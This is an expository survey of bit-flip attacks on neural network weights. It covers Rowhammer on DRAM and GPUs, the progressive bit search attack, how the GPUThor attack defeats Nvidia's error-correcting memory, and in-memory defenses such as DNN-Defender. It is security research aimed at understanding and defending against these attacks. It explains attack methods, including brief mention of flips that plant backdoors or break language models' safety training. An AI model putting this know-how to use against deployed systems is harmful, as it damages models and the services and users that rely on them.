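# Detecting and tolerating malicious bit flips in neural network weights

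## How a flipped bit damages a neural network, and what a defense can do about it

A bit-flip attack alters a neural network's behavior by deliberately changing its stored bits, usually a few bits in its weights. Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training and multiplies with its inputs when it runs. A deployed network keeps millions or billions of them in memory. An attacker who changes them there doesn't need to influence the training data or craft special inputs. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy, while a targeted attack changes the output only for inputs the attacker chooses, such as pictures of one class.

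*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces bit-flip attacks back to attacks on cryptography. Much of the research on neural networks flips the bits in software and assumes that the attacker can hit whichever bit does the most damage, but several groups have flipped bits in real memory chips. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists physical attacks that degraded networks in ordinary computer memory, planted a backdoor with a single flip and, on graphics cards, broke the safety training of language models. How pressing the danger is in practice remains disputed. The same study reports that the maintainers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, declined a patch against flips in cached data that several requests share, because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

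### How weights sit in memory

Training normally produces weights as floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. To save memory and time, many deployed networks instead use quantized weights, which are small integers, often of 8 bits, with a scale factor shared across a layer or block of weights. The usual method, described in *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), divides the largest weight in a layer by 127 to get the scale factor, then divides every weight in the layer by that factor and rounds the result. When the network runs, it multiplies each integer by the scale factor to recover approximately the original weight.

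The integers follow a convention known as two's complement, in which the top bit counts negatively:

integer = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0

In 8-bit two's complement, the number 85 is stored as 01010101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. Flipping the most significant bit, which counts as −128, changes this to 11010101, or −128 + 85 = −43. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.85 to −0.43. Flipping the least significant bit instead would change 85 to 84 and the weight to 0.84, a difference too small to matter in almost any network.

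A single flipped bit can reverse a network's decision. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a toy network with two outputs, where the larger output decides the class. One weight in the last layer is stored as the 4-bit number 1111, which represents −1. Multiplied by a scale factor of 1/7, this gives a weight of about −0.14. For a certain input, the outputs are 0 and −0.14, so the network picks the first class. Flipping the top bit gives 0111, which represents 7, so the weight becomes 1. The outputs are then 0 and 1, and the network picks the second class. A real layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so one wrong product usually matters much less.

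Integers at least put a ceiling on the damage: no single flip can move an 8-bit weight by more than 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight in the layer. Floating-point weights have no such ceiling. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, spends one bit on the sign s, eight on an exponent e and seven on a fraction m, the mantissa. The value is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) works out how a bit flip in each field of a floating-point weight x changes its value. Flipping the sign bit turns x into −x, and flipping a mantissa bit changes x by at most half its size. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from 0, multiplies x by 2^(2^p) if the bit was 0 and divides x by the same factor if it was 1. For the top bit of an 8-bit exponent, that factor is 2^128, about 3 × 10^38. Most weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, and every such number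 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, so flipping that bit makes most weights enormous.

| Format | Before | Bit flipped | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, scale factor 0.01 | 0.85 | lowest | 0.84 |
| 8-bit integer, scale factor 0.01 | 0.85 | top | −0.43 |
| FP16 (5 exponent bits) | 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.500488 |
| FP16 (5 exponent bits) | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| BF16 (8 exponent bits) | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

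The longer exponent also makes BF16 more vulnerable to bit flips than FP16, the other common 16-bit format, as *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found for language models.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights and estimated that 40 to 50% of the weights contain a bit that, if flipped alone, would reduce the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. In small models that recognize handwritten digits, using low-precision weights reduced that share from 50% to 1–2%. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the weights and intermediate values of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, while it answered multiple-choice questions. When they flipped only the top exponent bit, with an average of about 1.5 flips per run, accuracy fell to near guessing in 10 of 100 runs. Flips in sign and mantissa bits had little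 effect until they reached about one bit in 100,000.

Quantization therefore removes the worst case only for the numbers it covers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the biases and normalization weights that quantized models keep in wider formats.

### Rowhammer

Attackers mostly use Rowhammer to flip bits in memory that belongs to someone else's program. DRAM, a computer's main memory, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the system refreshes every row at a fixed interval, typically 64 milliseconds. Each access activates a row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. An attacker who activates one row (the aggressor) often enough can drain cells in a neighboring row (the victim) before the next refresh,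 without permission to read or write the victim row. *RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) recounts the tests that revealed the problem, in which 110 of 129 memory modules showed Rowhammer errors. Denser chips need fewer activations. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) reports about 139,000 for DDR3 memory and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4.

The attacker can flip only the few memory cells that are weak enough to flip this way. Their positions and the direction in which they flip vary from chip to chip, and a cell that has flipped once will very probably flip again. Attackers therefore hammer their own memory first to map the weak cells, then get the operating system to place the victim's weights on them. Abumandour and colleagues calculated that in a very resistant module, with one weak cell in 100 million, an attacker who has mapped one gibibyte has about a 0.26% chance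 of being able to flip one particular bit. Ordinary modules are much more vulnerable. A survey they cite found a median of 33 weak cells per million across 40 DDR4 modules.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh, a family of circuits, mostly inside the memory chip, that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early. Their trackers are small, typically 4 to 28 entries per memory bank according to *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), so an attacker can hammer many rows at once until the tracker misses the ones next to the target. *TRRespass* (2020) demonstrated this on DDR4. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended Rowhammer to graphics cards, and *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) reverse-engineered the improved version of target row refresh in DDR5 and flipped bits on all 15 devices tested. The intended successor to target row refresh counts the activations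 of every row. It is optional in the DDR5 standard, and current DDR5 systems do not support it, according to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*.

### Progressive bit search

Each flip takes effort, so the attacker's choice of bits matters. Choosing them at random works poorly against quantized weights. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, it lost less than 1% of its accuracy. Their alternative, progressive bit search, works on a copy of the model and became the standard attack.

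1. The attacker runs a small batch of inputs through the network and computes the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The clean network's own outputs serve as the desired ones, so the attacker needs no labeled data.
2. Backpropagation, the calculation that also drives training, yields the gradient of the loss for every stored bit, an estimate of how much the loss would change if that bit changed. By the formula for two's complement, the gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight times the scale factor times the bit's place value (−128 for the top bit). High bits of sensitive weights therefore tend to lead the ranking.
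3. Within each layer, the attacker picks the bit with the largest gradient in absolute size. If the gradient indicates that a flip would raise the loss, the attacker flips the bit, measures the actual loss and restores the bit.
4. The attacker compares the measured losses across the layers and makes the most damaging flip permanent.
5. With that flip in place, the search starts again from step 1, until accuracy has fallen far enough or the attacker runs out of flips.

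Step 3 measures the loss because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and flipping a top bit changes a weight by a large amount. Repeating the steps also matters because every flip changes the gradients of all the other bits.

In 2019, this procedure reduced the 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing also yields 0.1%. The larger ResNet-50 needed only 11 flips. Rakin and colleagues suspect that errors grow as later layers multiply them. In VGG16, another image classifier, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy on a ten-class test to 10%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues caution that this explanation may be too simple for other architectures.

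Later attacks need fewer flips. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) used one well-chosen flip in BF16 to push each of seven language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, below chance on two benchmarks. When they flipped only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took up to seven. They searched only for flips that keep the weight within its layer's normal range, so a check for unusually large values would miss them.

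Random flips do little damage on average but are occasionally disastrous. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes flipping random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three per 10,000. The model collapsed in some runs, and in representative cases a single one of the flips reproduced severe damage.

### What the attacker knows

A defense can look strong or useless depending on how much the attacker knows. The weakest attacker knows nothing about the model and flips whatever bits the memory chip allows. This can still damage a model with floating-point weights. Hong and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 99% from single flips in this setting. Against 8-bit weights, the attack mostly amounts to random flipping.

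Progressive bit search assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, but not the data or settings used in training. This assumption is realistic for the many products that run openly published models. Other attacks assume only partial knowledge of the model, and the one by Abumandour and colleagues needs only the architecture.

An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Woo and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the protections inside the memory. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) presents a defense that randomly shifts the positions of vulnerable bits, and it assumes the attacker knows the mechanism but not the random numbers the defender draws. That restriction is fair as long as the attacker cannot read or guess those numbers. Keeping the mechanism itself secret is a much weaker basis for a defense. Memory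 makers kept the details of target row refresh secret, and *TRRespass* blames this "security by obscurity" for leaving systems exposed for long periods.

### What a defense can do, and what it costs

A defense can prevent a flip, detect it, repair it or tolerate it. Prevention happens in the memory, most commonly through target row refresh. It protects every program on the machine and needs no knowledge of neural networks. But better prevention often requires new hardware, which the owner of a model may not control.

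One way to detect a flipped bit is to keep a checksum or hash of the correct weights in trusted storage and compare it with a fresh one while the model runs. Another is to monitor the network's internal activity for unusual patterns. Both methods only raise an alarm, and *SANAI* (2026) objects that an alarm does not repair the damage. Somebody still has to stop or reload the model, and any answers it gave between the flip and the check may already be wrong.

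Repairing a weight requires some record of its original value. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) discusses two ways to keep one. Storing several copies of every sign bit and taking a majority vote is robust but multiplies the memory and bandwidth required. Error-correcting codes use less of both, but they need more check bits for every additional flip they are to correct. Approximate repair needs less storage. Ko and colleagues store only enough information to recover the range that contained the original value, then substitute a typical value from that range.

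A defense can detect an attack without fully repairing the damage. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting an attack, locating the damaged layer and resetting suspicious weights as separate steps. Its system caught between 74% and 95% of attacks on language models but only partly restored the models' performance. It restored image models to nearly their original accuracy.

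Tolerance leaves the flip in place and limits its consequences. Hong and colleagues capped the output of neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%. This does not necessarily make an attack harder, because an attacker needs to find only a handful of vulnerable weights. Rakin and colleagues saw no clear relation between the number of bits used to store each weight (4, 6 or 8) and the number of flips their attack needed. They also tried to make the network tolerate flipped bits by training it with them, but this failed. They attributed the failure to the size of the search space, since some of the 93 million bits always remain vulnerable.

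Every defense takes extra storage, adds running time, lowers clean accuracy (the accuracy when no bit has flipped) or requires retraining. Check bits, signatures and spare copies all take up storage; current graphics cards, for example, set aside 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. Yan and colleagues cite DeepDyve, which has a second network check the first and adds 9.1% to the computation. They also cite a method that converts part of the weights to single bits and lowers clean accuracy by about 4.1%. Retraining takes computing time and often requires the original training data, which someone who has downloaded a finished model may not have.

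## Error-correcting memory on Nvidia graphics cards

Error-correcting memory protects all the data in a machine's memory, so it doesn't require changing or retraining the neural network. The memory controller stores a few check bits with each block of data and uses them to test the block when reading it back. Engineers designed these error-correcting codes for accidental faults, which rarely hit the same block twice. A Rowhammer attacker can flip many bits in a small area. On Nvidia's cards, researchers demonstrated an attack that defeated the code about a year after one that the code had stopped.

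### How SECDED works

Nvidia's workstation cards use a SECDED code, which corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. A toy version with four data bits shows how. The data bits occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a word, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. The controller sets each check bit so that a group of positions contains an even number of ones:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
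- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

An eighth bit makes the number of ones in the whole word even. The data 1011 therefore become 0110011, followed by a 0.

Each position belongs to a different combination of checks, and when one bit flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position. If the bit at position 3 flips, checks 1 and 2 fail, and 1 + 2 = 3. The number of ones in the whole word is now odd, so an odd number of bits has flipped. The controller assumes that only one did and flips the bit at position 3 back.

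Suppose position 5 flips as well. The two flips cancel out in check 1, but checks 2 and 4 fail and point to position 6, which did not flip. The word again contains an even number of ones, which a single flip could not produce, so the controller reports an uncorrectable error.

If position 1 flips too, all three checks fail and the number of ones is odd, just as if only position 7 had flipped. The controller therefore "repairs" position 7, which was correct. The word now has four wrong bits but passes every check, so the program receives 0110 instead of 1011, a case of silent data corruption.

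| Flipped positions | Stored word | Failed checks | Number of ones | Controller's response | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0110011 0 | none | even | none | 1011 |
| 3 | 0100011 0 | 1, 2 | odd | flips position 3 | 1011 |
| 3, 5 | 0100111 0 | 2, 4 | even | reports an error | none |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1100111 0 | 1, 2, 4 | odd | flips position 7 | 0110 |

### GPUHammer and Nvidia's first advice

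In *GPUHammer*, three researchers at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. Reading memory takes up to four times as long on a graphics card as on a processor, which is too slow for one thread to hammer a row effectively, so they ran many threads in parallel. They found eight bits they could flip in the four banks they tested (a bank is a section of a memory chip with its own set of rows).

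The attack in *GPUHammer* assumes that attacker and victim take turns on the same card, as some cloud services allow. The researchers placed the victim's model in memory so that a single bit flip hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight. This reduced the accuracy of each of five ImageNet classifiers to below 1%, in the most extreme case from 80% to 0.1%.

All eight flips were isolated, so a SECDED error-correcting code (ECC) can repair them. The researchers told Nvidia about the flips in January 2025, and in July the company published a notice recommending that users turn on ECC. The notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), said the researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". On the A6000, system-level ECC has to be turned on manually. Some newer cards also have error correction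 inside the memory chips that turns on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

Not everybody turns on error correction, because it takes up memory and can slow models by up to 10%. The check bits use 6.25% of the memory, which on a 48-gigabyte card is 3 gigabytes, or room for about 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. *GPUBreach* (2026), a later paper from the same group, describes an attack that takes control of the host computer. It assumes that error correction is off, on the grounds that people who don't share their card or don't run machine learning may prefer to keep the memory and speed. Cloud customers may not have the choice. When the Toronto group rented three other models of card for its next study, the provider had left error correction off and gave customers no way to enable it.

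Attacks on server memory also gave reason to doubt the advice. In 2018, VUSec, the security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reliably flipped bits in DDR3 server memory despite its error correction, in an attack called *ECCploit*. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to Intel servers with DDR4 memory. They used it to corrupt the public keys with which a server checks digital signatures, so that the server accepted messages never signed with the real key. Both attacks exploited the fact that reading a block takes measurably longer when the memory controller has to correct it. An attacker can use this delay to find weak cells one at a time, without triggering an uncorrectable error, and then flip several of them together. *GPUHammer* cited *ECCploit* as a warning that attacks with several flips per block might follow.

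### GPUThor

In *GPUThor* (August 2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues tried to produce so many bit flips that some would fall into the same block.

To get past target row refresh, earlier attacks on graphics cards activated a couple of dozen rows equally often. Only one or two of these were aggressors, the rows next to the victim, and the rest were decoys. Attacks on processors had long used uneven patterns, which activate the aggressor much more often than the decoys. These patterns are harder to produce on a graphics card, because its memory system merges repeated requests for a row into a single activation when they come from the same group of threads. Lin and colleagues found that requests from different groups stay separate. They also concluded that target row refresh on these cards probably acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, rather than once per interval as earlier work had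 assumed. A pattern can therefore span several intervals and activate mainly the aggressor for most of that time. Their pattern activates the aggressor 6.6 times as often as *GPUHammer* did.

With error correction off, they hammered four banks on each of four workstation cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, for 24 hours per bank. The counts per gigabyte are extrapolated from those four banks, which hold half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on the other cards. The last two columns count 16-byte blocks, the unit that Nvidia's error-correcting code appears to protect.

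| Card | Flips found | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

There were 387 double flips and 2 triple flips in total. Lin and colleagues also ran the older *GPUHammer* pattern on the same cards and got between 19 and 658 flips.

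The number of double flips is close to what chance alone would produce. If every bit flips independently with probability p, the expected number of blocks with k flips among N blocks of 128 bits is approximately

N × C(128, k) × p^k

where C(128, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 128. For the A5000, N is about 16.8 million and p about 4.4 in 100,000. This gives 263 double flips, against 306 observed, and half a triple flip, against 2 observed. For the A6000 it gives 48 double flips, against 53. So GPUThor did not need any special method for placing flips side by side. It needed volume. The formula also explains why error correction coped so well with the older attack: the 22 flips that the *GPUHammer* pattern caused on the A6000 give odds of roughly 1 in 140,000 of even one double flip. Defenders should worry about the exponent. An attack that doubles the rate of flips gets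 four times as many double flips and eight times as many triple ones.

Lin and colleagues could turn on error correction only on the A6000, which they owned. Hammering four of its memory banks produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent data corruption. The errors occurred about once per hour, and they estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000. They also gained root access (full control of the host computer) from a program without special privileges. Finding suitable flips took about four days.

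The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes these results as if the 387 double flips had occurred with error correction on and the researchers had gained root access in that setting on all four cards. The paper reports the 94 errors and root access with error correction on only for the A6000.

### What gets through to the weights

The demonstrated attacks on error-correcting memory were designed to take over the machine, not to degrade a model. The risk they pose to stored weights depends on how many bits flip within one 16-byte block, which holds sixteen 8-bit weights or eight 16-bit weights.

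If only one bit in a block has flipped, the card corrects it and the model runs normally. This stops the *GPUHammer* attack, and also progressive bit search unless the attacker can flip other bits in the same block as each chosen bit. The 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18, for instance, would almost certainly be scattered over many blocks, and the error-correcting code would undo them all.

Two flips in the same block normally cause an uncorrectable error, which crashes the job. On the cards tested, such an error stops every program on the card, including other users' programs, until somebody resets the card. Lin and colleagues found that programs already on the card keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after the error and can still use the damaged data. The host cannot issue new calls to the card in that time, so a wrong answer probably has little chance of reaching a user. The main harm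 is the interruption to service. Assuming each error takes 0.3 hours to recover from, they calculate that an attacker could keep an A6000 out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

Nvidia's repair mechanism adds to the problem. After an uncorrectable error, the card replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and the ninth such error in a bank sets a flag that makes the card eligible for replacement as defective. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. Server cards from the A100 onward can confine an uncorrectable error to the program it affects, so other users are not disrupted.

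Three flips are the dangerous case, because the card flips a fourth bit, logs an ordinary correction, and passes on the block with four wrong bits. In a block of 16-bit floating-point weights, 8 of the 128 bits are top exponent bits. Four wrong bits in random places would include at least one of these about 23% of the time, but the flip makes the weight much larger only if it goes from 0 to 1. A triple flip is therefore a real threat to a floating-point model if the attacker can cause one.

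Triple flips were rare in these tests. With error correction off, only the A5000 showed any, two in a quarter of a gigabyte, and the A6000 showed one with it on. These counts probably overstate the risk to a stored model, because the tests filled the memory with patterns that encourage flips. More than half of all flips came from a single arrangement, with ones in the victim row and zeros in the aggressor. Real weights are a mixture of ones and zeros, and a triple flip needs three weak cells that all hold the vulnerable value. An attacker can influence which part of the model lands on a weak block, but the operating system and driver place memory in whole pages, so the attacker cannot shift the weights bit by bit to put the most damaging one on the right cell. The extra wrong bits also make a targeted attack harder, because it has to leave most of the model's behavior intact.

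An attacker with root access can get around error correction by writing new weights into memory, because the card will calculate fresh check bits for them. Error correction guards only against changes that bypass normal memory writes, and it cannot distinguish a malicious write from a legitimate one.

### Nvidia's code is not the textbook one

It is also uncertain whether the card detects every double flip. Nvidia has not published its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the pattern of errors that it splits each 32 bytes into two 16-byte halves and protects each half with one check byte. They saw the card repair two simultaneous flips in the same 32 bytes, which it could do if each half contained one flip.

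One check byte cannot give 16 data bytes strict SECDED protection. Eight checks can pass or fail in 2^8 = 256 combinations. The data and check bits together make 128 + 8 = 136 stored bits. One combination has to stand for "no error", and each possible single flip needs a combination of its own, which makes 136 more. Now take any one bit and let it flip together with each of the other 135 in turn. The pairs produce 135 combinations, all different from each other, and to detect every double flip, none of these may match the combination for a single flip. That adds up to

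1 + 136 + 135 = 272

which is 16 too many. With 128 stored bits the sum is exactly 256, so eight check bits can protect at most 120 data bits in this way. For 128 data bits, the textbook code needs nine.

Either the card treats some double flips as single ones and delivers wrong data without reporting an error, or Nvidia uses its 16 check bits per 32 bytes differently from what the researchers inferred. The second explanation fits the measurements somewhat better. If each 16-byte half had its own check byte, any data bit could pair with at least 8 of the other 127 to produce a double flip that looks like a single one. Alongside 94 uncorrectable errors, there should then be about six silent corruptions from double flips, but Lin and colleagues report only one silent corruption, and it came from a triple flip. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and weak cells may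 not be spread evenly. The card also often changed further bits when it reported an uncorrectable error, leaving between 2 and 13 wrong bits in the 32 bytes, whereas a textbook decoder would leave the block unchanged.

### Which cards are affected

GPUThor caused no flips on several other cards, each tested on one gigabyte of memory. These included the A30 with HBM2 (stacked memory, common in server cards), the RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, and cards of the newer Ada generation with GDDR6, such as the L4 and L40. An appendix to the paper also lists no flips on the A10 and the laptop version of the RTX 3080, which are from the same Ampere generation as the four vulnerable cards, so a card's generation doesn't reliably predict whether it is vulnerable. The memory chips may come from a different manufacturer or have a different form of target row refresh.

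These results don't show that the other cards are safe. The A6000 went from 22 flips to 57,247 when the researchers improved their attack pattern, so a low count doesn't establish that a card is robust. HBM3 and GDDR7 also support error correction inside the memory chip. It hides single flips, as on the H100 and the RTX 5090, but several flips at once may still get past it. This has already happened with processor memory. ETH Zürich researchers stated that on-die correction does not stop Rowhammer on DDR5, according to The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025).

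### Error counters as an alarm

Error correction can help reveal an attack even when it fails to stop it. The card counts the errors it corrects and records the rows it retires, and an administrator can monitor both. Single flips are far more common than triple flips (the A5000 showed about 47,000 flips for every triple), so an attacker searching for a usable triple flip should cause a very noticeable spike in corrected errors.

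Lin and colleagues point out two gaps in the card's error records. The card retires rows only after uncorrectable errors, so silent corruption never appears in the record of retired rows. The counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, then largely stops counting. On the A6000, the most effective data pattern caused about 1,500 flips per hour, so an attacker who sustained that rate could exhaust the counter within hours. An administrator who later checks only the total might see a large, unchanging number and take it for an old fault.

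An alarm based on corrected errors can also miss an attack if it starts counting too late. The search for weak cells causes many corrections, but the attacker can finish it before the victim arrives, since weak cells stay where they are. Afterwards the attacker needs to hammer only the rows next to the known block, and even the A5000 averaged less than one flip per row, so the final attack might add only a handful of corrections. An alarm that covers the card's whole history, including earlier customers, has a much better chance of detecting the attack than one that starts with the victim's job. Ordinary users can also read the count of corrected errors, and the researchers used it to learn when they had flipped a bit. Hiding the count from users would help a little, but corrections also slowed the researchers' own programs, which gave them the same information faster.

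### Nvidia's second notice and stronger codes

Lin and colleagues informed Nvidia in April 2026, and the company published new guidance in August. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for research, passed the guidance on to its members. Nvidia still recommends error correction, but as one of several defenses. It also advises owners to turn on the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It recommends monitoring corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and retired rows, and reviewing which users share a card. For higher assurance, it recommends its data center products. OSG warns that error correction is not a complete defense and that a driver update alone does not fully solve a hardware problem.

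Turning on the IOMMU blocks the route to root access that starts from an uncorrectable error, but in the researchers' test the silent corruption led to root access even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU also doesn't protect weights on the card itself, because it protects the host's memory. For a model owner, the researchers' other advice, reported by The Hacker News, is more useful: to avoid sharing a card with strangers and to restrict untrusted programs on it.

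A stronger code would help, but it would need more check bits. To correct two flips in 128 data bits, a standard code needs 16 check bits, twice as many as Nvidia now sets aside, and a 17th to reliably detect a third flip. This 17-bit code would have corrected all 387 double flips and detected both triple flips. Lin and colleagues suggest Chipkill, a type of code that IBM promoted for servers in the 1990s. Chipkill can correct any number of flips within one chip's share of a block, so it can recover the data even if a whole memory chip fails. It is less suited to stopping an attacker, whose flips may be spread over several chips. The researchers expect any stronger code to use noticeably more storage and bandwidth than the present 6.25% and 10%, and they leave efficient designs for graphics cards to future work. By the formula above, each additional flip that a code can handle makes a successful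 attack much rarer, but only while the rate of flips stays low. Protections inside the memory system, such as refresh management and activation counting, are meant to keep that rate low.

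## DNN-Defender and other protections inside the memory system

An error-correcting code repairs flips after they happen. Other designs are meant to prevent flips in the rows that hold a network's weights. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) proposed DNN-Defender, a memory system that moves the most sensitive weights to another row before an attacker can finish hammering the neighboring rows.

### How DNN-Defender works

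The defender first runs progressive bit search on a copy of the model until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and lists the flipped bits. The defender then restores the copy and repeats the search, skipping every bit already listed, so each round finds a new set. The rows that contain the listed bits become target rows. More rounds give more protection but increase the memory's workload.

While the model runs, the memory controller keeps moving the target rows. It uses RowClone, a technique that copies a row within the chip in under 100 nanoseconds by activating the source row and then immediately the destination row. A swap takes four steps:

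1. The controller picks a random row in the same section of the chip and copies it to a reserved row.
2. It copies the target row into the random row's place.
3. It copies the random row's data from the reserved row into the target row's old place.
4. It copies a less important row into the reserved row. This recharges the less important row, and the copy then serves as the random row for the next swap, which can skip step 1.

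Copying the row to a new location protects the weights by writing fresh charge into the cells, so the attacker has to start again from zero. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker learns the new location and starts hammering beside it, so the move doesn't hide the weights. An ordinary refresh would reset the attacker's progress too. On a real chip, moving the row also helps because the new location may not have a weak cell in the right place.

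Each target row has to move before the attacker reaches the number of activations that flips a bit. If that threshold is T_RH, one activation takes T_ACT and one swap takes T_swap, a memory bank can protect at most

N = (T_ACT × T_RH) / T_swap

target rows. A swap takes 270 nanoseconds. For the whole simulated memory of 16 banks, Zhou and colleagues put the limit at about 28,000 rows with a threshold of 4,000 activations, and 7,000 rows with a threshold of 1,000.

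### Simulated results and costs

DNN-Defender exists only in simulation. Zhou and colleagues modeled the circuits and fed the results into simulators of the memory and the computer. They compared DNN-Defender with three general defenses that also move memory rows, using an 8-bit ResNet-20 that classifies small images into ten categories.

| Defense | Flips attempted | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
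| None | 20 | 10.90% |
| Randomized Row-Swap | 342 | 75.65% |
| Secure Row-Swap | 378 | 75.92% |
| SHADOW | 985 | 88.80% |
| DNN-Defender | 1,150 | 91.71% |

The last line is the model's clean accuracy. DNN-Defender lost no accuracy because it protected exactly the 1,150 bits that the attacker tried to flip, and the simulation assumes that a protected bit never flips. The table therefore shows the accuracy if every swap is made in time, but the simulation didn't test whether swaps happen in time.

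The design adds 0.02% to the chip's area. Its latency is lower than SHADOW's at every threshold, and it uses 1.6% less power at a threshold of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need about 1,180 days to break it at a threshold of 4,000, compared with 894 days for SHADOW. These comparisons don't measure how much slower a model would run than on unprotected memory.

By rough estimates from the paper's formulas, a bank that protects the maximum number of rows would spend half its time swapping. If swapping were limited to 5% of the time, the memory could protect only about 1,500 rows at a threshold of 4,000. A DDR4 row typically holds 8 kilobytes, so 1,500 rows hold about 12 megabytes, roughly the size of one ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights. A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights fills about 850,000 rows, far more than the maximum of 28,000.

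Swapping can also cause bit flips, because each swap activates rows. *Scalable and Secure Row-Swap* (Woo, Saileshwar and Nair, 2022) describes an attack that breaks Randomized Row-Swap in under a day by exploiting the extra activations from the swaps. In DNN-Defender, each swap activates the reserved row twice. If an activation takes 46 nanoseconds, as in DDR5, and the threshold is 4,000 activations, every target row has to move about 350 times per 64-millisecond refresh interval. Six target rows that share a reserved row would then activate it about 4,200 times, which could flip bits in neighboring rows unless the chip refreshes those rows too or leaves them empty.

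### Attackers who choose other bits

The ranking helps only if the attacker targets the listed bits. Zhou and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defense, skips the protected bits and continues the same search among the rest. With 2,000 bits protected in VGG-11, an image classifier, this attacker still succeeded. Protecting 8,000 bits raised the number of additional flips needed about sixfold, and after protecting 24,000, the attack did little more damage than random flips.

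The paper puts those 24,000 bits at about 4% of the model, but a standard VGG-11 for small pictures has about 74 million weight bits, so the share is closer to 0.03%. This difference matters less than it seems because the memory moves whole rows of 65,536 bits. The VGG-11 fits into about 1,100 rows, and the 24,000 listed bits would probably be spread across most of them. The ResNet-20 fits into about 33 rows. For models this small, the defender could skip the ranking and protect every row, which would leave the attacker no unprotected weights to target. The ranking matters for models too large to protect completely, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test any of those.

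In a large model, an attacker has many alternatives to the protected bits, since each round of DNN-Defender's own search finds another set that ruins the model. That search is untargeted, and a targeted attack would rank the bits differently because it measures the loss on chosen inputs. DNN-Defender's list also covers only the quantized weights, not the biases and normalization weights that Abumandour and colleagues attack. These parameters take up little space, so a defender who thought of them could add their rows with little overhead.

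### DRAM-Locker

*DRAM-Locker* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), from the same team, protects the weights by blocking access to the rows beside them. The memory controller keeps a table of locked rows in 56 kilobytes of fast memory and skips any read or write to those rows. The weights stay unlocked because the model reads them constantly.

The locked rows may contain another program's data. To reach it, that program has to issue a special instruction that swaps the locked row with an unlocked one elsewhere. The program can then use its data, which is no longer next to the weights. After 1,000 reads and writes, the controller locks the row again.

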